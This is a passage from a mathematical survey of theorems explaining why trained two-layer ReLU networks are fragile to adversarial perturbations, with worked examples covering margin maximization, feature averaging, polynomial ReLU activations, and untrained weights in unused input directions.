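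Both results also hold for the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$. They require the network to classify every training example correctly at some point in training, which the proofs express as a threshold on the loss. With the logistic loss, if the losses of all the examples add up to less than $\ln 2$, each one is below $\ln 2$, the loss at a score of zero, so every example is classified correctly. The theorems don't guarantee that training reaches this threshold, but in practice large image networks can fit even random labels.

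This implicit bias is called margin maximization because minimizing the norm with the smallest output margin fixed at 1 is equivalent to maximizing that margin with the norm fixed. Lyu and Li expected the bias to improve robustness. They kept training convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 long after the networks had fitted the data, and l2 robustness improved noticeably on both training and test images.

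### Why a large output margin can leave the boundary close

The expectation is correct for a linear score $w \cdot x$. By the distance formula, among all $w$ that give every example an output margin of at least 1, the one with the smallest $\|w\|$ puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example.

In a network with hidden units, the norm also includes the output weights and the constants $b_j$. A large negative constant can protect an input by keeping a unit off for all nearby inputs, but it also increases the norm. Vardi and colleagues illustrated this conflict with a dataset of perpendicular inputs.

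Let there be 10,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions. Example $i$ has the value 100 in coordinate $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so every input has length 100. The first 5,000 examples belong to class +1 and the rest to class −1. Consider two networks that have one hidden unit per example, with an output weight of +1 or −1 to match that example's class:

| | Negative constants | No constants |
|---|---|---|
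| Input weight of unit $j$ on coordinate $j$ | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Constant $b_j$ | −1 | 0 |
| Output of unit 1 at example 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value inside every other unit's ReLU at example 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Distance from example 1 to the boundary | 50 | 1.41 |

Both networks give every example an output margin of exactly 1. In the network with negative constants, unit $k$ is active only where coordinate $k$ is above 50. A perturbation of example 1 shorter than 50 can't raise any other coordinate above 50, so the other units stay inactive. It also can't lower coordinate 1 from 100 to 50, so unit 1 stays active and the score stays positive.

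In the network without constants, the other 9,999 units are exactly at their switching points. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to class −1 gives a perturbation of length $0.04 \times \sqrt{5000} \approx 2.83$. It switches on all 5,000 units with negative output weights. Each lowers the score by 0.0004, so the score falls by 2, from 1 to −1. In the network with negative constants, the same perturbation only raises the values inside those units from −1 to −0.9992, so none of them switches on and the score remains 1.

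The fragile network has the smaller squared norm, 10,001 compared with 20,004 for the robust one. Multiplying a unit's input weights and constant by a positive factor and dividing its output weight by the same factor leaves the score unchanged but can change the norm. With the factors that minimize each network's norm, the gap is even larger, and the squared norms are 200 and 20,004. Almost all of this difference comes from the robust network's negative constants, which make it robust.

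This pair of networks only illustrates the proof, because the dataset has three times as many examples as the theorem allows and the network without constants is not exactly a KKT point. The KKT conditions don't allow its constants to be zero.

### The theorem

Vardi and colleagues consider inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They first prove that if the inner product of any two inputs has absolute value at most $c\,d$, for some constant $c < 1$, then a network with one hidden unit per input classifies all of them correctly and resists every perturbation shorter than $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt{d}$. As in the example, each unit points toward one input and has a negative constant that keeps it off near the others. Random points on the sphere meet the condition with high probability, even if there are many more points than dimensions.

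The main theorem shows that training doesn't find such a network. Let $m$ be the number of training examples, $p$ the largest inner product in size between two different inputs, and $q$ the share of examples in the smaller class. The dataset must satisfy

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

Then for every KKT point there is a single vector

$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{q}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right)$$

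with $\eta > 0$, that reverses the prediction for every training example. Subtracting $z$ from an example of class +1 gives a score of −1 or lower, and adding it to an example of class −1 gives a score of 1 or higher.

The proof gives explicit constants, so we can compute the bound for the perpendicular inputs above. In $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, the theorem allows up to 3,333 of them. For 3,332 inputs, half in each class, $z$ is at most 8.7 long, while a robust network for the same inputs resists any perturbation shorter than 50. If the number of perpendicular inputs grows in proportion to $d$, the length of $z$ stays bounded while the inputs get longer.

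The theorem holds for networks of any width and for any starting weights, as long as training reaches the loss threshold. Making a network larger therefore doesn't help here, although the law of robustness suggests that robust networks may need to be large.

The theorem does not cover adversarial training, because adversarial training also lowers the loss at perturbed inputs. The network without constants scores −1 at the perturbed version of example 1, so its adversarial loss there is high. Training against perturbations of length 2.83 would therefore push the weights away from this solution.

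### The three steps of the proof

The KKT conditions determine what each hidden unit looks like:

$$w_j = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i v_j s_{ij} \, x_i, \qquad b_j = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i v_j s_{ij}$$

The number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ measures how much example $i$ matters and is zero unless the example's output margin is exactly 1. The factor $s_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active at $x_i$, 0 if it is off, and can be any value in between if the unit is exactly at its switching point.

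Each unit's weight vector is therefore a combination of training inputs, and its constant is the sum of the coefficients. If $x_i$ has coefficient $a$ in $w_j$, it contributes $a \|x_i\|^2 = a\,d$ to the unit's response to $x_i$ but only $a$ to the constant, so the constants are tiny by comparison. In the example's robust network, each unit has a single coefficient of 0.0002, so the KKT conditions would require a constant of 0.0002 instead of −1.

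Take a training example $x_i$ of class +1 and move it to $x_i - z$. The proof then has three steps:

1. The starting score is exactly 1. If some example had a larger output margin, its $\lambda$ would be zero, so its score would have to come entirely from its small inner products with other examples. At least one of those examples would then need very large coefficients. But such large coefficients would push that example's own output margin above 1, which would make its $\lambda$ zero too, a contradiction.
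2. The units with positive output weights can't raise the score. Their weight vectors contain inputs of class +1 with positive coefficients and inputs of class −1 with negative ones. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, moving against $\sum_i y_i x_i$ lowers the value inside every one of these units.
3. The units with negative output weights lower the score by at least 2. Some of them may be off at $x_i$, so the proof divides the move into two parts. The first part brings all of them to their switching points or beyond, which takes only a short move because their constants are so small. During the second part, the sum of their outputs rises steadily. It can't rise too slowly, because these same units have to bring the score of every example of class −1 down to −1, which requires large enough coefficients.

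The score therefore ends at −1 or lower. The argument for examples of class −1 is the same with the signs reversed.

This mechanism differs from the one in the random-weight theorems, which require the gradient to stay almost constant. Here the gradient can change a lot, as it does in the example when 5,000 units switch on at once. The proof requires only that every switch helps the attacker.

### One perturbation for many inputs and networks

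The vector $z$ is a universal perturbation, except that its sign depends on the input's class. In the network without constants, moving slightly more than 2.0 along this direction reverses the prediction for all 10,000 inputs, compared with 1.41 for the best perturbation of a single input. The universal perturbation has to be longer because half of it changes the coordinates of the input's own class, which has almost no effect on the score.

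In the two-class theorem, an attacker must subtract $z$ from inputs in one class and add it to inputs in the other. This differs from the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for ImageNet, which are the same for every class.

The theorem also gives one explanation of transfer. The direction of $z$ depends only on the training data, so the same direction works against every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach on that data, whatever the network's width or starting weights. But this doesn't explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw perturbations transfer between networks trained on disjoint halves of MNIST. If all the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, the directions computed from two disjoint halves are usually nearly perpendicular too, so a perturbation built from one half should have little effect on a network trained on the other.

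### Experiments beyond the size limit

Vardi and colleagues tested whether the theorem's limit on the number of examples matters in practice. They placed points at random on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, gave them random labels and trained two-layer ReLU networks with the exponential loss. Since the gradient nearly vanishes late in training, they started with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and raised it by 10% every 100 iterations until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

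The experiments used networks with 1,000 hidden units and varied $d$ from 100 to 1,000 and the number of training examples from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{1.5}$. At $d = 1{,}000$, this is a range from about 32 to about 31,600 examples, and the theorem covers only the smallest of these sizes. Examples counted as being on the margin if their output margin was within 10% of the smallest. The experiments measured how far these examples had to move along $\sum_i y_i x_i$ to reverse all their predictions. The distance was always well below $\sqrt{d}$, the scale at which a perturbation can turn one input into another. All the examples were on the margin at $d^{0.5}$, and at least 92% were at the larger sizes, so one short perturbation reversed the predictions for almost the whole training set.

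In a second experiment, they set the number of examples equal to $d$ and varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units. The size of the perturbation hardly changed, as the theorem would suggest.

The experiments are good evidence that the size limit comes from the proof technique, as Vardi and colleagues conjectured. They are weaker evidence that training fails to find robust networks that exist for larger training sets. The robust construction needs one unit per example, so a network with 1,000 units is too narrow once there are more than 1,000 examples. With random labels, the law of robustness also limits how smooth such a narrow network can be. Because random labels can't be predicted, the experiments can measure robustness only on the training data.

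### Clustered data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theorem to test data. Their data come from $k$ clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centers have length $\sqrt{d}$, and each point is a center plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate. Only the centers have to be nearly perpendicular, so the training set can be much larger than the input dimension.

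They proved three results about two-layer ReLU networks on such data:

- With at least $k \ln^2 d$ training examples, which is enough for every cluster to appear, every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly. This holds even if the network has far more parameters than examples.
- A robust network exists. It has one unit per cluster, with a negative constant, and for nearly all new examples it resists perturbations of length $\sqrt{d}/8$.
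- At every KKT point, one vector of length $O\big(\frac{1}{q}\sqrt{d/k}\big)$ reverses the prediction for nearly all new examples, where $q$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. As before, the sign depends on the class.

If each class contains a sizable fraction of the clusters and the number of clusters grows with $d$, this vector becomes small compared with the inputs, and training finds a network that is accurate but not robust.

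The intuition comes from a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centers, each multiplied by its label and divided by $d$. At a cluster center, the score comes almost entirely from that one center, but the gradient contains all $k$ of them, so an attacker can move the input along every cluster's direction at once. With 25 perpendicular centers of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, the boundary is 20 away from each center. The network with one unit per cluster responds only to the nearest center, and its boundary is 50 away. Frei and colleagues proved that trained ReLU networks, like the linear classifier, are sensitive to the directions of all the clusters, even though they could respond to one cluster at a time.

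If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbor classifier labels new examples correctly, and only a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$ can make it misclassify them. The training data therefore contain enough information for robust classification, but the trained network does not use it.

This version also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on disjoint training sets. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_j y^{(j)} \mu^{(j)}$, where $\mu^{(j)}$ is the center of cluster $j$ and $y^{(j)}$ its label. It depends on the distribution rather than on the training examples, so the same perturbation works against two networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters.

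The networks in this theorem generalize well and are still fragile, so fragility doesn't require harmful overfitting. Tanay and Griffin claim that overfitting tilts the boundary toward the data, and the theorem doesn't rule this out as an additional cause in other settings.

### Near-orthogonality and real images

The conditions on the data are much stricter than comparing the number of examples with the number of dimensions suggests. Random points in 3,072 dimensions, the dimension of CIFAR-10, typically have inner products of around 55 in absolute value, and the largest, $p$, is more than twice that in even a small sample. The limit of $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$ then allows only about eight training examples. With so few examples, the explicit constants in the proof also don't give a small perturbation. The theorem is informative for random data only in far higher dimensions.

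The condition is harder to meet for photographs, because many of them resemble one another. If the cosine of the angle between two training images is 1/6, the limit on the number of training examples is below two. Vardi and colleagues' extension to larger datasets applies the same condition only to the examples on the margin, but nobody can tell before training which examples those will be. Their experiments used more examples than the limit allows, but random points in 1,000 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, so the experiments don't settle whether the result holds for photographs.

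Clustered data relax the condition only modestly. In 3,072 dimensions, the assumptions of Frei and colleagues allow at most nine clusters, even if the centers are exactly perpendicular and have length 55, while the noise has length about 1. With noise of standard deviation 1 per coordinate, even two clusters would need more than a million dimensions. The assumptions also make the two classes linearly separable with high probability, so classifying them does not require hidden units. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including when no linear classifier can separate the classes.

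Theorists choose such data mainly because it is tractable. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) still uses perpendicular inputs to analyze the whole of training for two-layer ReLU networks on regression tasks. The theorems therefore establish a mechanism by which standard training can produce a fragile network when a robust one exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether the same mechanism operates on photographs.

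The mechanism also depends on the activation function. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust classifiers for clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU instead of the ordinary one.

### Deeper networks

The argument combines two claims, that gradient flow converges to a KKT point and that networks at KKT points are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The first claim has been proved for deep networks. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem allows fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers, but not skip connections or bias terms in deep networks. In their experiments on CIFAR images, the normalized output margins also converged in a DenseNet, which has both. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025)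 extends the theory to deep networks that are not homogeneous.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the KKT conditions describe practical networks. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses them to infer whether an example was in a network's training set. The method relies on the prediction that the weights are a combination of gradients computed at the training examples, and the paper reports that the theory holds in practice for architectures outside its formal assumptions.

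The second half still covers only two-layer networks. Vardi and colleagues named deeper networks as an open question, and no one appears to have extended their theorem to that case yet. In a deeper network, the first layer's weight vectors are still combinations of training inputs, but a proof would also have to track the perturbation's effect through the later layers.

### Training for a finite time

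The theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training with infinitely small steps. For gradient descent with ordinary steps, Lyu and Li's proof requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU networks. Results for large steps have similar restrictions. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) notes that an earlier analysis of two-layer networks assumes linearly separable inputs and an activation function whose slope never reaches zero. The paper instead studies a ReLU classifier on three points that no linear classifier can separate.

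Even when the limit is the right one, approaching it can take extremely long. Smorodinsky and colleagues analyzed a network with two ReLU units and a single input,

$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0, w_2 x + b_2)$$

trained on two points, −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between them. They proved that both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to this boundary once the network classifies both points correctly. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

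A common initialization sets the constants to zero, which puts the boundary at exactly 0 if the network classifies both points correctly. If the starting weights are unequal, training then pushes the boundary away from 0 before it slowly returns. In about one in ten successful runs, the boundary's distance from 0 is eventually at least $1/(w_1 - w_2)$, and $w_1 - w_2$ grows only like $\ln t$. With a step size of 0.05, the boundary in such a run is still about 0.08 from the best position after a million steps. Bringing it within 0.01 would take more than $10^{40}$ steps.

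An error of 0.08 is too small to count as an adversarial weakness, since the boundary is still 0.92 away from the nearer point. But the example shows that a theorem about the limit of training may not describe a network after any realistic amount of training. Here the trained network is less robust than the limiting one, though on nearly perpendicular data a network could in principle be more robust if training stopped early enough.

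Vardi and colleagues didn't test this possibility in their experiments, because they trained their networks until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far lower than in ordinary training. In experiments on image networks, Lyu and Li found that longer training improved robustness, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it reduced robustness.

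## Theorems about averaged features and unused input directions

Vardi and colleagues use a KKT argument to prove that certain trained networks are fragile, but their result concerns the limit of infinite training and doesn't determine what each hidden unit learns. Two other analyses of two-layer ReLU networks follow the weights during training. In one, each hidden unit learns an average of many useful patterns, so an attacker can reverse the prediction by changing all of these patterns slightly. In the other, training never changes the weights in directions that the data don't use, so the random starting weights remain there for an attacker to exploit.

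### How gradient descent averages features

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same clustered data as Frei and colleagues. The $k$ cluster centers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ again have length $\sqrt{d}$, but they are exactly perpendicular. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters. Half of the hidden units have a positive output weight, and the other half have a negative one of the same size. Training changes only the input weights and the constants.

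They proved that ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss soon gives all units with a positive output weight nearly the same input weights:

$$w \approx \lambda \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{class } +1} \frac{\mu_j}{d}$$

Units with a negative output weight learn the corresponding sum for class −1. The factor $\lambda$ is the same for all units and grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps, while the constants stay negligible. The network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ reduce its accuracy almost to zero.

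The averaging comes from how gradient descent updates a unit. Each training example of class +1 that activates a positive unit adds a multiple of itself to that unit's weights. The noise in an example is about as long as its cluster's center, so at the start some examples in every cluster activate the unit. The starting weights are so small that the first step outweighs them, and from then on every training example of class +1 activates every positive unit. The total multiples stay nearly equal across examples, because an example with a smaller output margin has a steeper loss and so adds more of itself at the next step. All clusters of a class therefore contribute almost equally to each of its units.

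Unlike the KKT argument, this proof covers a finite number of steps from a random start, and it doesn't assume that the network already fits the data. But it requires very small starting weights and a very small step size.

### The attack with ten clusters

Take 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with the first five in class +1. Each center has length $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. Up to a constant factor, the trained network computes

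$$f(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{\mu_j \cdot x}{d}\Big) - \max\Big(0, \sum_{j=6}^{10} \frac{\mu_j \cdot x}{d}\Big)$$

At the center $\mu_1$, the two terms are 1 and 0, so the score is 1. An attacker moves the input against all five centers of class +1 and toward all five centers of class −1:

$$\rho = -t(\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_5) + t(\mu_6 + \dots + \mu_{10})$$

This lowers the first sum by $5t$ and raises the second by $5t$, so the score becomes $1 - 10t$ and reaches zero at $t = 0.1$. Because the ten centers are perpendicular, the length of $\rho$ is

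$$0.1 \times \sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{3072} = \sqrt{3072/10} \approx 17.5$$

In general, the distance is $\sqrt{d/k}$ if the classes have equal numbers of clusters. Noise typically shifts the score by only about 0.06, so it hardly affects the result. As in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, the same direction works for every input, up to sign.

A classifier that picks the class of the nearest center is much more robust, and comes very close to the best possible robustness on such data. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that no classifier can be robust to perturbations longer than $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 39.2 here. Two examples from opposite classes with the same noise are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a perturbation of half that length can move either one to the midpoint. Whatever label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of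 them.

With ten clusters, averaging therefore loses a little more than half of the possible robustness. The perturbation is still 32% as long as a center, which is far from imperceptible. By comparison, changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation about 6% as long as the image. Since the relative length is $1/\sqrt{k}$, the averaging network would need about 250 clusters to be vulnerable to a perturbation that small. The theorem's guarantee is weaker than this direct calculation. For two equal classes, the perturbation in the proof has length $4\sqrt{d/k}$, which is 70 here and longer than the centers.

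### Training on cluster labels

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to predict the cluster instead of the class. The network has $k$ outputs, one per cluster, each with its own few hidden units, and softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. To classify an input, one adds up the probabilities of the clusters in each class and picks the class with the larger total.

They proved that gradient descent now aligns each unit with a single cluster center. The cross-entropy loss rewards output $j$ for responding to cluster $j$ and penalizes it for responding to any other cluster, including those of the same class. Training on two labels does not penalize responses to other clusters in the same class. The resulting two-class classifier resists perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is the best possible order. The proof guarantees a radius of $\sqrt{d}/10$, which exceeds $\sqrt{d/k}$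 only when there are more than 100 clusters.

But cluster labels don't guarantee this solution. Li and colleagues constructed a network in which the weights for cluster $j$ are $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all the centers in the same class. After division by $d$, its outputs at $\mu_1$ are 2 for the correct cluster, 1 for each other cluster of class +1 and 0 for every cluster of class −1. The network classifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, but its weights still contain the class averages, and perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ make it misclassify inputs.

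The following table compares the distance from a cluster center to the decision boundary in 3,072 dimensions, ignoring noise:

| Network | 10 clusters | 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| averaged features | 17.5 | 1.8 |
| counterexample with cluster labels | 27.7 | 3.5 |
| one center per output | 39.2 | 39.2 |

The robust and non-robust networks with cluster labels both fit the training data. The remedy therefore depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which leads to the robust network when training starts from small weights.

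### Experiments on averaging

Li and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with $k = 10$ clusters, $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates and 1,000 training examples. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1. The networks still behaved as predicted. With two labels, each unit's weights had nearly the same cosine with all five centers of its class. With ten labels, each unit's weights aligned with one center, and the network was more robust to PGD.

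Averaging persisted when the number of examples was raised to 50,000, when the centers had unequal lengths, and when the cosines between centers were as high as 0.009, which still leaves them almost perpendicular. But it did depend on a small step size and small starting weights.

They also trained wider networks on the synthetic data with adversarial training. The units partly separated the clusters, though less cleanly than with cluster labels, and the networks became much more robust. Training with perturbations of length 40, close to the limit of 39.2, gave the best results. So in this setting, the difference between standard and adversarial training comes at least partly from how much each separates the features.

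For real images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and split the MNIST digits into even and odd. They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, from scratch on either the two merged labels or the original ten. For comparison, they converted the ten outputs into a two-class score by summing one group's outputs and subtracting the other's. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust to PGD attacks under both the l2 and l-infinity norms.

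These results support the remedy but don't show that averaging is the main reason image networks are fragile. The standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench also learned from all ten labels, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%. Averaging could still occur within each class if the network merges many local patterns, such as the parts of an object, into one fragile pattern. Li and colleagues conjecture something like this and point to earlier studies in which labeling the parts of objects improved robustness. The idea is hard to test directly because nobody has a complete list of the patterns in a photograph.

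They also looked for averaging inside image networks. They kept the earlier layers of a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained a new two-layer classifier on its internal features. With two labels, the new units mixed the average features of the classes in each group, and with ten labels they mostly separated them. The same happened with image features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. CIFAR-10 images form clusters much like those in the theorem when represented by CLIP's features, but not when represented by raw pixels. This evidence can explain why a modest change in the features reverses the prediction, but not why a tiny change in the pixels produces that change in the features.

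### A modified ReLU that separates the clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights brings a wide two-layer ReLU network close to the averaging network, up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues later proved this in their setting, where the output weights stay fixed. The original conjecture also lets training change the output weights.

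The conjecture also had a positive half, about a modified activation that Min and Vidal called the polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. The response of a hidden unit with weights $w$ is

$$\frac{\max(0, w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With $p = 1$, this activation is the ordinary ReLU. For an input $x$ of length 1, it equals the ReLU response multiplied by the $(p - 1)$-th power of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. A unit with a large $p$ therefore responds weakly to inputs that are not closely aligned with $w$.

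This change affects which directions the units learn. While the weights are still small, a unit's direction moves toward a weighted sum of the examples that activate it, and each example's weight is proportional to its cosine with the unit raised to the power $p - 1$. Suppose that a positive unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one center of class +1 and 0.3 with another:

| $p$ | Pull toward the two centers | Effect on the 2:1 ratio of the cosines |
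|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | moves toward 1:1 |
| 2 | 2:1 | stays the same |
| 3 | 4:1 | becomes more unequal |

The ordinary ReLU evens out the differences between centers, while any $p$ above 2 amplifies them until the unit follows a single center.

A network that has learned single centers is also harder to attack if $p$ is large. Raising the inner products with five opposing centers from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.5 to their combined response with $p = 1$, but only 0.005 with $p = 3$. With a large $p$, an attacker therefore gains little from small changes along many centers. Min and Vidal proved that with $p \ge 2$, the classifier with one unit per center resists nearly every perturbation up to $\sqrt{d/2}$ if the noise is low enough. They did not prove that training finds this classifier. They analyzed only the early phase of training, on a dataset made up of the exact cluster centers.

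Min and Vidal supplied the missing proof in 2025. For every $p$ above 2 and sufficiently low noise, gradient flow reaches a classifier whose robustness is close to the theoretical limit, without training on adversarial examples. The proof uses squared error instead of the logistic loss and covers a limited span of training time. It also assumes that each unit starts either clearly closer to one center than to the others or clearly away from all of them, and that at least one unit starts near each center. Random weights in high dimension don't meet this condition because they are nearly perpendicular to every center. In experiments, networks with random starting weights still converged to the robust classifier, but more slowly.

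In their experiments on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with $p = 3$ came close to the limit, while two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a tanh network and logistic regression all fell well short. So did a network that cubed the ReLU but didn't divide by $\|w\|^{p-1}$. For any fixed $p$, that network can represent exactly the same functions as a pReLU network, since its output weights can absorb the division, so its failure must come from training rather than from what it can express. The tanh result shows that ReLU isn't the only activation with this problem.

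The explanation is less complete for real images. In the 2024 experiments, pReLU networks were also more robust at telling even from odd MNIST digits, but their units did not learn individual digits, contrary to what the theory would suggest.

### Weights that training never changes

Feature averaging concerns directions that help classify the data. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied directions in which the data don't vary. They assumed that every input lies in a linear subspace of dimension $d - \ell$, which leaves $\ell$ unused directions. Their network is $f(x) = \sum_i u_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x)$ with $m$ hidden units. Its output weights are fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, and its input weights start as independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, a standard choice.

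The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so every update does too. The part of $w_i$ outside the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. This part doesn't affect the score of any natural input, but it does affect the score once an attacker moves the input off the subspace.

If $n_a$ units are active at an input, the part of the score's gradient outside the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

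$$\sqrt{\frac{n_a}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

Suppose that the data use 216 of 3,072 directions, so that $\ell = 2{,}856$, and that half of the units are active. The theorem then guarantees a length of at least 0.48, and a typical value is 0.68. A score of 4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence, so by the distance formula the boundary is about $4.6/0.68 \approx 6.8$ away. If the coordinates are about 1 in size, this is 12% of the input's length. For CIFAR-10 pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a change of 8/255 per pixel has an l2 length of about 7. The untrained weights alone could therefore account for a perturbation of the usual size.

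Because units may switch along the way, Melamed and colleagues also constructed the perturbation explicitly. Let $\hat{w}_i$ be the part of $w_i$ outside the subspace. For an input with a positive score, the perturbation is a multiple of

$$\sum_{u_i < 0} \hat{w}_i - \sum_{u_i > 0} \hat{w}_i$$

and for an input with a negative score it is the opposite. In high dimension, the vectors $\hat{w}_i$ are almost perpendicular to one another. Moving along this sum therefore raises the value inside each unit with a negative output weight and lowers it inside each unit with a positive one. Every switch then helps the attacker. The gradient itself would include only the active units, and the proof couldn't control what happens when the others switch on.

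The perturbation is at most of order

$$|f(x)| \cdot \frac{m}{n_-} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

where $n_-$ is the number of active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to the score. The direction is the same for every input in the subspace, up to sign. The dimension of the data matters less than one might expect. Data that use half of the directions give $\sqrt{d/\ell} \approx 1.4$, and data that use 1% give about 1.0. The factor becomes large only when the data use nearly all of the directions, reaching 10 at 99%.

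As $d$ grows, input length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, but the scores of the examples with the smallest output margin grow at most like $\log^2 d$, because the logistic loss is almost flat beyond that point and training effectively stops. The perturbation therefore becomes small relative to the input.

This result supplies the further argument that the random-weight theorems need, because training provably preserves the network's initial fragility in the unused directions. The result is also consistent with the increase in vulnerability that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured when they enlarged images by copying pixels, which adds only unused directions. The length of the perturbation should stay about the same as it spreads over more pixels, so the change per pixel should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pixels.

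Adversarial training can avoid this weakness, because its perturbed inputs no longer lie in the subspace. The gradients then have components in the unused directions, so training can reduce the weights along them.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the starting weights cause the weakness, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues proved that when the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the gradient outside the subspace is at most $\beta\sqrt{2 n_a \ell / m}$. The standard value of $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Reducing it to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$, which is 78 times smaller for $d = 3{,}072$, brings that gradient down to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or less. A perturbation perpendicular to the subspace would then have to be about as long as the input to reverse a score of constant size.

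Weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, has the same effect more gradually. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies the unused weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and nothing else changes them. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, shrinking them by a factor of 78 takes about 87,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST images projected onto 32 directions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks outside the subspace. Attacks within the subspace worked about as well as before, so smaller starting weights address only the adversarial examples that come from directions outside it.

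Other evidence on these remedies is mixed. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports that the choice of initial weights changed robustness by 5% to 15% under large attacks on Cora and CiteSeer, two datasets of linked scientific papers. This supports the idea that initialization matters in general, but not this particular mechanism. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, and suggests that such regularization can make networks more vulnerable by compressing their internal features into fewer dimensions.

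Small starting weights don't prevent feature averaging, and in Li and colleagues' experiments averaging depended on them. A ReLU network trained on clustered data can therefore avoid the weakness in unused directions and still be fragile because it averages features. Changing the activation alone isn't enough either. In Min and Vidal's 2025 experiments, pReLU networks with large starting weights were not robust, which they attributed to the unused directions. Only the combination of small starting weights and the pReLU gave nearly optimal robustness.

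### Why photographs are different

Photographs don't lie exactly in a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. But if each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, the remaining 5% puts a typical image about 3.1 away from that subspace in l2 distance, while a change of 8/255 to every pixel moves the image only 1.74. The other 2,856 directions are therefore not really unused at the scale of adversarial perturbations. Training changes the weights in those directions too, although the gradients are likely to be weaker there than in the main directions.

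Natural images may instead lie near a curved surface, as in the dimpled manifold model of Shamir and Melamed. Different parts of a curved surface can extend in different directions, so the data may together use every input direction even if the surface has a low dimension. Melamed and colleagues left this case open.

The theorem about unused directions requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units in the CIFAR-10 example, though Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the proof. The theorem also assumes that each unit in the first layer is connected to the whole input. A convolutional filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colors has 27 input weights, and small patches of photographs vary at least a little in all 27 directions. The argument therefore doesn't apply directly to the first layer of a convolutional network, unless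 the images have been enlarged by copying pixels, which makes neighboring pixels identical.

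## Relabeling experiments on non-robust features

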